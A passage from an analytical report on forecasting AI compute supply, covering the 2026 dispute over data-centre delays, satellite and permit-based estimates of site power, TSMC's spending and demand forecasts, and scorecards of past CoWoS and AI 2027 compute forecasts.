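In 2026 analysts disagreed publicly about how much of the year's planned data centre capacity would open on time. The dispute began with a February report by Sightline, which tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026), and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late.

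On 1 April Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the United States in an article about shortages of electrical equipment. According to Futurism, 12 GW was due in 2026 and only a third of it was under construction. Semafor summarised the finding as delays or cancellations for nearly half of the year's projects. Other outlets soon ran headlines about cancellation, although Sightline's February report had counted only nine cancelled projects.

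Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June with SemiAnalysis's own records of individual sites. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and lease out. They found that two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. In their view, Sightline had mostly counted large, publicly announced projects, including many that nobody should have expected in 2026. For example, in June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus with its first phase planned for early 2026, but it was still looking for a developer and a customer.

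A stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the one it was defending. But other data support its complaint about coverage. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from the satellite-monitoring firm SynMax, put additions in the United States alone at about 11 GW. The two numbers needn't match, because Sightline left out small sites and those announced before 2024, but a count that misses that much of 2025 is a poor basis for predicting the total in 2026.

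SynMax's figures also show how both sides could be partly right. Nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 GW, had at some point been due to open in 2026. By April SynMax thought that about 200 projects, totalling 10 GW, were likely to do so. That was about a third of the original capacity, but close to all the capacity added in 2025. Sightline's own analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record.

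Project delays were still common. About 40% of the sites due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to a Financial Times analysis of SynMax data described in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reported that Oracle had already delayed some of OpenAI's sites from 2027 to 2028.

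Delays reduce a year's total by less than the share of projects that slip, because late projects from the year before also arrive. In Sightline's data, 26% of the projects due in 2025 slipped, many of them into 2026. Suppose 10 GW is due one year and 15 GW the next, and a quarter of each slips by a year. The second year then gets 11.25 GW of its own projects and 2.5 GW from the first, for a total of 13.75 GW, which is 8% below plan.

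Evidence from later in 2026 doesn't show a collapse. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported record construction in the first half of the year and a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main US markets. That left hardly any empty space for chips if a new site was late. Patrizio's July report that up to half of 2026 capacity could be delayed adds no new evidence. It cited a firm called Currence this time, but the figures were the same as Sightline's from February, including the count of 777 sites.

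The claim that half of 2026's capacity would be cancelled was wrong. Half of the announced capacity could quite plausibly miss its announced date, but mainly because developers announce projects so freely. The 2027 statistic has the same flaw. Only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due that year was under construction in April 2026, but construction takes 12 to 18 months, so builders could still start much of the rest and finish it in 2027.

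### Finding data centres from above

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project finds them through news reports, company statements and satellite images, then looks for permits from local authorities. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Developers usually need an air-quality permit for the generators, and the application can reveal how many buildings they plan and how much power they expect to use.

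The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of computing power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, size and number of fans, and then calculates:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, corresponds to about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact, and Epoch says about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

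Satellite images are particularly useful for checking a developer's schedule. DataOne, which was building a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. The shell went up very quickly, but images from mid-December showed workers still installing the second set of cooling units, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that only about 25 MW was running. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a finished data centre, and longer if it can't yet see cooling or power equipment.

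In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast the months in which five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. The last column gives later estimates for a rough check of these forecasts. They scale the computing capacity in Epoch's June 2026 data to its November power figures, with facility power taken as 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies and 1.4 times for the others.

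| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | What later estimates suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached around March |
| xAI Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 0.7 GW in April, 1 GW probably around July |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | Just under 1 GW at most in November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Just under 1 GW at most in November |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About 0.6 GW in late May, over 1 GW by November |

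All five sites seem to have been late, most of them by two to eight months. But by November three had passed 1 GW. The other two, the Microsoft and Meta sites, may have been close, and Epoch's power estimates are uncertain enough that both could easily have passed it too. The forecasts were a good guide to how much power the five sites would have at the end of 2026, but they were not accurate to the month.

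The method misses some data centres. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a range of 30–79%. The database mostly covers the United States and can miss sites below 100 MW, which together may hold a lot of compute. Standard Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling units outside.

Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so its data mostly extend only two to three years ahead. Companies can change their plans even within that period. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Microsoft became the user of that expansion, according to Epoch's June data, so a forecast of the expansion's total capacity could still be correct, but a forecast of OpenAI's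 compute that included it would be wrong.

### What power commitments settle

For sites of a gigawatt or more, a specialist with permits and frequent satellite images can probably forecast the total power in use to within a factor of 1.25 up to about a year ahead. Builders have to start most of the sites that will come online in that year before it begins, and delays of a few months partly cancel out between one year and the next. In the second year, new construction, flexible-use agreements and on-site generation can add capacity that isn't yet visible. By the third year, the forecaster is mostly judging which developers will carry out their plans.

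Power and site commitments mainly help predict where and when chips can run. If the New Mexico campus opens in 2029 instead of 2027, the chips meant for it will still exist, and their owner can install them elsewhere if it has space. A single late site affects which company has the compute more than it affects the world total. But if powered sites were scarce everywhere, chips would pile up in storage and buyers might reduce their next orders. TSMC has done its own checks of US power supply for this reason.

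The amount of compute per megawatt also varies between sites. New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 and Colossus 2 had about 946 MW. Yet Epoch's June data projected roughly 820,000 H100-equivalents for New Carlisle by late June and 1.1 million for Colossus 2 by July. On those figures, Colossus 2 supports nearly 50% more compute per megawatt, because the two sites use different chips. An owner can likewise raise a site's compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, and no power permit or satellite image would show that in advance.

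## How demand, cancellations and disruptions change committed supply

The argument's fourth premise is that companies finish the capacity they have committed to and use it for AI. They usually finish a plant once they have paid for its tools. But how many plants they start depends on the demand they expect years later, and since 2021 chipmakers' forecasts have been both far too high and far too low.

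### Guessing demand years ahead

TSMC has to choose how much to build years before it sells most of the wafers. It starts from its customers' forecasts but can't simply add them up. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said he believed every customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose two chip designers are competing to supply the same data centre with 100,000 chips, and each expects to win. Both would be honest in their forecasts, but the forecasts would total 200,000 chips. TSMC therefore also talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers, makes its own estimate of the whole market and then uses its judgement. Wei admitted that the result might be wrong.

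TSMC's forecast of its AI revenue can change a lot in a few months. In October 2025 it expected this revenue to grow at an annual rate of at least the mid-40s in percent, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. In January 2026 it raised the rate to the mid-to-high 50s over a five-year period. Over five years, growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 and growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5, so the January forecast implied about 50% more AI revenue at the end of the period. By July Wei would not give a number because it kept rising.

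A chipmaker also has to weigh the cost of idle fabs against the profit it loses by turning customers away. In the simplest model, a unit of capacity costs $c$ a year whether or not anyone uses it, and earns $m$ a year, before that cost, when someone does. The company should keep adding capacity $K$ until the chance that demand $D$ exceeds it has fallen to:

$$P(D > K) = \frac{c}{m}$$

Suppose $c$ is $40, $m$ is $100, and TSMC thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 80,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. It should build capacity for 110,000. If its expected range rises to 120,000 to 220,000, it should build capacity for 180,000. Predicting supply beyond the lead time therefore largely means predicting what TSMC will believe about demand. An AI company may value an extra wafer at far more than TSMC earns from it, but this affects how much TSMC builds only if the AI company pays a higher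 price or takes on some of the risk of idle capacity.

### From the 2021 plan to the 2026 shortage

In April 2021, during a global chip shortage, TSMC said it would invest about $100 billion over three years. It expected lasting growth from 5G phones and high-performance computing, and the Taipei Times (2021) reported that it also meant the plan to calm customers panicking about supply. According to a forum user's notes on the call (hist78, in *TSMC Q1 2021 Earnings Conference Call*), TSMC based the plan on customers' demand and commitments and had secured promises from its toolmakers. Fortune (2021) reported that about 80% of the first year's money was for the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

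| Year | TSMC's budget ($ billion) | Actual spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–28, raised to 30 in April | 30.0 |
| 2022 | 40–44, cut to about 36 in October | 36.3 |
| 2023 | 32–36 | 30.4 |
| 2024 | 28–32 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 38–42, narrowed to 40–42 in October | 40.9 |
| 2026 | 52–56, raised to 60–64 in July | |

TSMC spent $96.7 billion from 2021 to 2023, close to its original plan. A SemiWiki writer had expected more than $100 billion because TSMC tends to be conservative with its numbers, and TSMC's January 2022 budget of $40–44 billion for that year alone seemed to support this. Then sales of phones and computers weakened. In October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, TSMC cut the year's budget to about $36 billion. It attributed roughly half of the cut to the outlook for demand and half to late deliveries of tools.

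The caution seemed justified at first, because TSMC's dollar revenue fell about 9% in 2023. TSMC kept its spending near $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024 and didn't pass its 2022 peak until 2025. The AI build-out had begun in late 2022, and Chiam and colleagues think this lower spending is why TSMC was unprepared for the surge in N3 demand.

The low spending explains only part of the 2026 shortage, because TSMC would probably have run short even without the cuts. If it had spent as much in 2023 and 2024 as it did in 2022, it would have invested about $12 billion, or a fifth, more over the two years. Its 2026 capacity would have been less than a fifth higher, because much of that capacity came from spending in other years. An analyst on the July call assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big.

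A specialist could have predicted part of this, because two years of flat spending meant wafer output could not grow very fast in 2026, however strong demand became. But someone who treated the January 2022 budget as a commitment would have set that limit too high.

### Raising the plans in 2026

In 2026, by contrast, TSMC raised its spending plans. In April it said that spending would be near the top of its original range, and in July it raised the range by $8 billion. It spent $29.5 billion in the second and third quarters, about as much as in all of 2024. The midpoint of the budget rose by 15%, but new capacity rose by less because some of the increase went to higher tool prices, which Wei gave as the second reason for the increase, after demand.

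TSMC's estimate of the tools it needed rose 50% in the quarter after the end of 2025, and by July it was 90% above its end-of-2025 level. *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％* (林, 2026) reports that Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave these figures at an industry conference on 2 September. Hou said he had not seen demand grow this fast in 30 years. TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction, compared with four or five at a time in the past, and still could not meet demand.

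Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* points out that the budget rose by far less than 90%. One likely reason is that TSMC will not receive many of these tools, or pay for them in full, until 2027 or later. Toolmakers may also be unable to deliver everything TSMC wants. An estimate of needs is not a commitment until TSMC places the orders, though some toolmakers' results suggest that chipmakers are ordering heavily. Chiang (2026) reports in *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong* that Tokyo Electron expects annual operating profit to grow by nearly 90% as customers speed up spending.

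In October TSMC raised its revenue forecast again but left its capital spending budget unchanged, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. The company said it was too early to give a figure for later years. Less than three months before 2027 began, analysts' forecasts for TSMC's spending that year averaged $75 billion, according to 张. Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, about 20% above the average.

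These revisions mainly affect forecasts for 2028 and 2029, the years TSMC's 2026 spending is meant to supply. Someone who saw TSMC's confidential tool plan in December 2025 and assumed it wouldn't change would have been too low by almost a factor of two by July 2026.

### Plants that stopped or slipped

Intel's Ohio fabs, among its largest projects of the same period, show that production can be delayed by years after a company has chosen a site and started building. In January 2022 Intel announced two fabs there, costing more than $20 billion, with production planned for 2025. Construction began in 2022. In February 2025 Intel delayed production at the first fab to 2030 or 2031 and at the second to 2032, saying it wanted to match production to demand and manage its money responsibly. In July 2025 it said it would slow construction further.

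In March 2022 Intel chose Magdeburg, Germany, for two new fabs, which it planned to open in 2027. The German government later agreed to contribute nearly €10 billion. Intel put the project on hold in September 2024, before main construction began, and expected a delay of about two years. It cancelled the project in July 2025. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that Intel had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand.

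TSMC is much less likely than Intel to abandon a plant, because Intel was losing money and had few outside customers for its fabs. Intel's cancellations also had little direct effect on AI supply, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. But both companies made their plans during the boom of 2021 and 2022, and both cut back when it ended. A fall in demand affects all companies at once, so a forecaster who expects their delays to average out will be too confident.

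The following table ranks commitments from the hardest to reverse to the easiest.

| Commitment | What the company loses by stopping | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A line in production | Its income from the line, minus running costs | Which products it makes |
| Installed tools | Most of the cost of the fab | Which process they serve, as with TSMC's 5-nanometre tools |
| Ordered tools | Deposits and a place in the toolmaker's queue | Delivery dates, and which fab receives them |
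| A building under construction | The money spent so far, though the shell keeps some value | The opening date, by five years or more in Ohio |
| Land, permits and promised subsidies | Little, compared with the cost of a fab | Whether the company builds at all, as in Magdeburg |
| A budget for the year | Nothing on money it has not yet spent or contracted | The amount, even in October, as in 2022 |
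| A multi-year pledge | Some credibility with customers and governments | The amount, the schedule and the type of plant |

The biggest step in this ranking is between the building and the tools, because tools make up most of a leading-edge fab's cost. A company that has built only the shell can still avoid most of the spending by waiting. Tool orders are harder to interpret when tools are scarce, because another chipmaker will probably take any that the company gives up.

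### What could leave finished capacity idle

A company can also finish a plant on time and then lack orders for it. At first, a fall in demand would only shorten the queue of customers. If demand is 40% above supply, it has to fall by about 29% before any capacity is idle. For the analyst's range of 30–50% above supply, demand would have to fall by between 23% and 33%.

This cushion may be smaller than it looks. In a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they need in case they receive only part of it, and they drop the extra orders first when supply improves. TSMC announced a three-year plan to calm panicking customers, then cut a year's budget 18 months later. An analyst on the July call also said that TSMC's top five customers were becoming a larger part of its business than ever before, so a change of plan at one of them could cancel more orders. Wei was not worried, and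 pointed to the many new companies in the AI industry.

Orders depend on whether AI companies and cloud companies can keep raising money. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, partly because the financing had become more circular. For example, some of TSMC's customers finance or invest in the AI companies that use their chips. When a chip designer funds part of its own sales, a fall in its share price can reduce both its ability to invest and its orders. Wei says TSMC itself does not make such arrangements.

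Weaker AI revenue would affect chip supply more slowly, since a company with cash or long contracts can keep buying chips for some time. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought that revenue was limited by the supply of compute, not by a lack of customers. They reported that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more chips. If revenue stopped growing while new chips were still arriving, a compute shortage would no longer explain the limit. Lenders would probably notice this before fab operators did.

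If governments limited only the training of the largest AI models, companies could still use many of the same chips to run existing ones. A limit on data centres or total compute would reduce chip orders much more directly. Even a serious prospect of such rules could make investors cautious. By October 2026, calls to slow AI development, doubts about returns and rising interest rates had contributed to a sharp fall in Asian chip shares, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

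TSMC answered these worries on its October call, saying it saw no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. 박 reports that TSMC had checked the cloud companies' spending, finances, data centre construction and access to power, and that the demand remaining after these checks still exceeded supply. It had also sent teams to inspect data centre sites and power supply in the United States, and said the cloud companies were well prepared. In late November Hou again said advanced capacity was short, at a meeting Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy (DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026)).

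TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it would also bear much of the financial loss if it were wrong, and few outsiders can check as much. Its site inspections are good evidence that buyers will be able to use the chips it ships in the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about 2028 and 2029, the years for which it is now building fabs. Data centres take less time to build than fabs, so TSMC has to commit money to those fabs before most of the sites that will need their wafers exist.

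Wei said in July that he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then. In October he said that customers were still raising their requests and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). A forecaster can reasonably expect TSMC to use nearly all its leading-edge capacity in 2027, but a forecast for 2029 needs to allow for at least one downturn like that of 2022.

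### Sudden shocks

Most earthquakes and export controls change supply by less than the ordinary error of a forecast. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its tools were working again within ten hours. Export controls can leave finished chips unsold, as they did with Nvidia's H20, but in a shortage they mostly change who gets the chips made later. When an analyst asked in October 2025 about US limits on sales to China, TSMC CEO C.C. Wei said AI growth would be dramatic even without the Chinese market, according to VectorShift.

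A war over Taiwan would be far worse, because most of TSMC's leading-edge production is on the island, as are 13 of the nearly 20 plants it is building. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Plants in other countries could not replace the lost output for years. In September 2026 Taiwanese industry leaders called for the technology sector to concentrate less of its production at home, partly because of geopolitical pressure (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026)). Even if companies follow that advice, new fabs take too long to build for it to reduce the risk much before the end of the decade.

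Forecasters should treat a disaster of this size as a separate scenario with its own probability. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 97% chance of an ordinary year, in which supply follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a 3% chance of a war that cuts supply to 20. A single bell curve with the same overall mean and standard deviation, about 98 and 17, would put the chance of supply between 60 and 80 at 13%, when the true chance is about 2%. It would also put the chance of supply at or below 20 at about two in a million, when the true chance is 3%.

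The wider range therefore makes the forecast less useful in ordinary years and still hides the disaster. Keeping the war separate also makes it easier to use the right evidence for each part. Tool orders and construction sites are useful for predicting supply in an ordinary year but almost useless for estimating the chance of a blockade, which specialists in Chinese politics and military planning are better placed to judge.

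## Past capacity forecasts compared with what was built

The horizons given so far for wafers, packaging, memory and power are judgements based on lead times and commitments. We can check them by comparing old forecasts with what was built, but few published forecasts state a physical quantity and a date. Analysts mostly forecast revenue or share prices, which can rise even if chip output doesn't. Two sets of forecasts are specific enough to score: the trade press's estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and Romeo Dean's 2025 forecast of the world's AI compute.

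Errors are again ratios, so a forecast of 100 has an error factor of 1.25 if the outcome is 125 or 80. Where a forecaster gave a range, the score uses its midpoint.

### Forecasts of CoWoS capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures for what was built are estimates too. Epoch AI's year-end figures, taken from industry reports, are 13,000–16,000 wafers a month for 2023, 35,000–40,000 for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025. Some of those reports come from the same publications as the forecasts, so a figure treated as an outcome could be an old forecast that nobody corrected.

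Chip sales provide a partly independent check on the capacity estimate for 2025. Epoch AI calculates from them that the four largest designers needed packaging wafers equal to about 87% of the estimated capacity. Epoch's *AI Chip Components* puts the chance that they needed more than the estimated capacity at roughly zero. Real capacity is therefore unlikely to have been much more than a tenth below the estimate, though it could have been higher.

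Epoch uses 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026, but its dataset stops in 2025 and newer reports give higher numbers. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave 120,000–140,000 in June. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a report by the Taiwanese site TechNews, gave about 130,000 in September. The scores below use 130,000 as a provisional outcome.

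Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 rose quickly during 2023. In mid-2023 TSMC could process about 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* reported that DigiTimes expected 14,500–16,600 by the end of 2024, while its *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* gave the DigiTimes forecast as about 20,000. In August JPMorgan expected 28,000–30,000, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). Late that year the Taiwanese news site UDN put the target at 35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*.

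TSMC originally planned to reach 80,000 wafers a month by 2026, but in late 2024 a Morgan Stanley analyst thought it could reach that in 2025, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley*. The financial site MoneyDJ, which TechPowerUp cited, also gave 80,000. In December 2024 the newspaper Commercial Times expected 70,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 for the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).

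On 17 November 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS capacity from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000–130,000. iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* attributes the increase to TSMC's decision, after Jensen Huang visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, to add 20,000 N3 wafers a month, which would need packaging.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | For the end of | Wafers a month | Months ahead | Error factor |
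|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | DigiTimes | 2024 | 14,500–16,600 | About 18 | 2.4, too low |
| Mid-2023 | DigiTimes | 2024 | 20,000 | About 18 | 1.9, too low |
| August 2023 | JPMorgan | 2024 | 28,000–30,000 | 16 | 1.3, too low |
| Late 2023 | UDN | 2024 | 35,000 | About 13 | 1.1, too low |
| Late 2024 | Morgan Stanley and MoneyDJ | 2025 | 80,000 | About 14 | 1.1, too high |
| December 2024 | Commercial Times | 2025 | 70,000 | 12 | 1.0 |
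| December 2024 | Commercial Times | 2026 | 90,000 | 24 | 1.4, too low |
| Until November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 2026 | 100,000 | 13 | 1.3, too low |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | 13 | 1.0 |
| July 2026 | DigiTimes | 2027 | At least 200,000 | 17 | Open |
| September 2026 | TechNews | 2028 | 260,000 | 27 | Open |

The forecasts were good about a year ahead, but further ahead they were poor and always too low. This fits a lead time of about a year for a packaging line, because TSMC can still order much of the capacity that will exist in two years.

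TSMC's own long-range plan was no more accurate. In May 2024 the company planned to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which would more than quadruple the 2023 level, according to TrendForce's *TSMC More Ambitious on CoWoS Capacity Expansion, Targeting 60% CAGR by 2026* (2024). Starting from 14,500 wafers a month, that means at least 59,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC passed this level a year early, and the provisional outcome is 2.2 times as high. This is consistent with "over 60%", but it means the plan was useful only as a minimum.

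Tool orders had the same limitation. MoneyDJ reported in late 2024 that TSMC had already told toolmakers what it needed for 2026 and placed orders. Commercial Times later published its forecast of 90,000, which still seems to have been too low by a factor of 1.4. TSMC evidently ordered more tools afterward.

However, the accuracy of the two-year forecast for 2026 depends heavily on the actual figure. If Epoch's midpoint of 100,000 is right, the December 2024 forecast was only about 10% too low, and Morgan Stanley's November 2025 revision made its forecast less accurate. The mid-2023 forecasts would then be the only strong evidence of large errors in forecasts made more than 16 months ahead, and they date from the first months of the AI boom.

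Predicting when a shortage will end requires forecasting demand as well as capacity. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, expected the packaging shortage to last about 18 months, according to a SiliconANGLE report quoted in the forum thread *AI GPU production to be constrained till end of 2024*. The shortage would then have ended around March 2025, but in June 2026 TrendForce still reported a gap of around 20% between CoWoS supply and demand. TSMC had about twice as much capacity at the end of 2024 as DigiTimes had expected, so demand must have outgrown the early forecasts too.

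### Would a trend line have done as well?

CoWoS capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024. Assuming the same growth in later years, which requires no knowledge of packaging, gives 97,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, too high by a factor of 1.4, and about 250,000 for the end of 2026, too high by a factor of 1.9. The trade press was closer on both dates because its sources had some idea of TSMC's plans and could see that 2024's growth would not continue.

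A year later, extrapolating the trend worked just as well. Capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025, and repeating that growth gives 131,000 for the end of 2026. That almost equals the provisional outcome and is closer to it than the 100,000 that Morgan Stanley forecast until mid-November. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped most when the growth rate was changing.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 again differ from the trend. Two more years of 1.9-fold annual growth would bring capacity to about 240,000 by the end of 2027 and 450,000 by the end of 2028. Chen's report of at least 200,000 for 2027 is not far below that, and TrendForce reports a TSMC plan to expand by more than 60% by 2027, which gives a similar figure. But the forecast of 260,000 for 2028 is little more than half the trend figure. If it is too low by the same factor as the December 2024 forecast, capacity will be about 375,000.

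TSMC also told a symposium in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to at least a 19-fold increase. This forecast cannot be checked properly without knowing the 2022 capacity. If that was 8,000 wafers a month, the level DigiTimes gave for mid-2023, the forecast implies at least 151,000 in 2027. If it was 10,000, the forecast implies at least 189,000.

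In late 2024 the same Morgan Stanley analyst also expected TSMC's N3 capacity to rise from 90,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 120,000 in 2025, according to Wccftech. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate equivalent to 128,000 a month. The forecast was about 10% too low at most if it was for the end of the year, or 13–22% too high if it was for the year's average.

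The forecast growth of one-third almost exactly matches Epoch's estimate for the year to the last quarter of 2025. Extrapolating the 2024 trend would have given far too high a figure, because N3 shipments roughly quadrupled between the first and last quarters of that year.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the computing power available in that scenario. The production part doesn't rely on the scenario's most dramatic events until 2027, so it works as an ordinary supply forecast. It multiplies two growth rates:

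$$1.35 \times 1.65 \approx 2.2$$

The growth in computing power produced each year is the yearly improvement in chip efficiency (computing power per unit of chip area) multiplied by the yearly growth in the total area of AI chips produced.

Dean's H100-equivalent is nearly the same unit as Epoch AI's. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI counts only 8-bit operations. Most chips do half as many operations per second when each operation uses twice as many bits, so the two methods usually give the same ratio to an H100.

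Dean and Epoch AI differ slightly more in coverage. Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e. These chips made up about 14% of the compute in Epoch's data for the first three quarters of 2024, and probably less in 2025 as newer chips replaced them. Epoch, in turn, leaves out all but the largest chip designers.

Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, which implies production of about 13 million during the year. The table's estimates for 2026 assume that production grew 2.5-fold, the growth rate since 2024 reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

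| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean's figure | Estimate from Epoch's data | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in 2025 | 11 | 13 | 1.2, too low |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 1.1, too low |
| Production in 2026 | 25 | 33 (provisional) | 1.3, too low |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 | 53 (provisional) | 1.3, too low |
| Production in 2027 | 60 | | Open |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 100 | | Open |

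This is a good result for a forecast made with public information. The true errors could be smaller, because uncertainty in Epoch AI's sales estimates could account for part of an error of 1.2. The 2026 figures are even less certain. Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further, though they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July. If production only doubled in 2026, it came to about 27 million and the forecast was within 10%.

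The stock forecast for 2025 underestimated growth, but its high starting point offset part of the error. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch's data imply about 6.7 million. The forecast had the stock slightly more than doubling during 2025, but it tripled.

The comparison also depends on whether the stock includes chips not yet installed. The forecast describes its total as compute "available". If that means working chips, the actual total for 2025 was about 16 million or 12 million, depending on how long installation takes, and the forecast was too high.

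The forecast's accuracy also depends on when it is scored. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million, so a forecast of 18 million would have looked too high by up to a fifth. By May the estimate had risen to 20 million, and the same forecast looked 10% too low. One likely reason for the increase is that Epoch AI's earlier data on Nvidia's revenue ran only to October 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's publisher, found early in 2026 that compute growth was mostly on pace.

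A trend line might have been more accurate than this forecast. Dean estimated production at 2 million in 2023 and 5 million in 2024, a 2.5-fold increase. Repeating that growth each year gives 12.5 million for 2025 and 31 million for 2026, both within 10% of the later estimates. The close match was partly luck, because in Epoch's later data, combined production by Nvidia and Google grew about threefold between 2023 and 2024. Applying that rate from 5 million gives about 16 million for 2025 and 49 million for 2026, too high by factors of 1.2 and 1.5.

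The forecast was less accurate for power than for compute. It put the needs of AI data centres at 15 GW in 2025. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January total would draw over 10 GW for the chips alone, or over 20 GW with the usual site overheads. The forecast allowed 750 watts of site power for each H100-equivalent in 2025, but Epoch's figures imply about 1,300, so a planner using the forecast's allowance could have planned far too little electricity even with an exact chip count.

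### Turning packaging into compute

The argument's fifth premise is that capacity converts into compute at a known rate. Dean's forecast is a good test of this premise because Dean states each step of the conversion.

TSMC had announced that it would expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected it to beat that plan and double capacity each year, because it had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024. Dean then divided the growth by 1.2 to allow for lower yields and line changes as packages became harder to make, which gave the forecast of 1.65-fold annual growth in chip production.

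The table below splits growth in compute production into growth in packaging capacity and growth in compute per packaging wafer. Capacity is the average over each year, assuming it rose in a straight line between year-ends.

| Growth over the previous year | Dean's assumption | 2025 | 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Compute per packaging wafer | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
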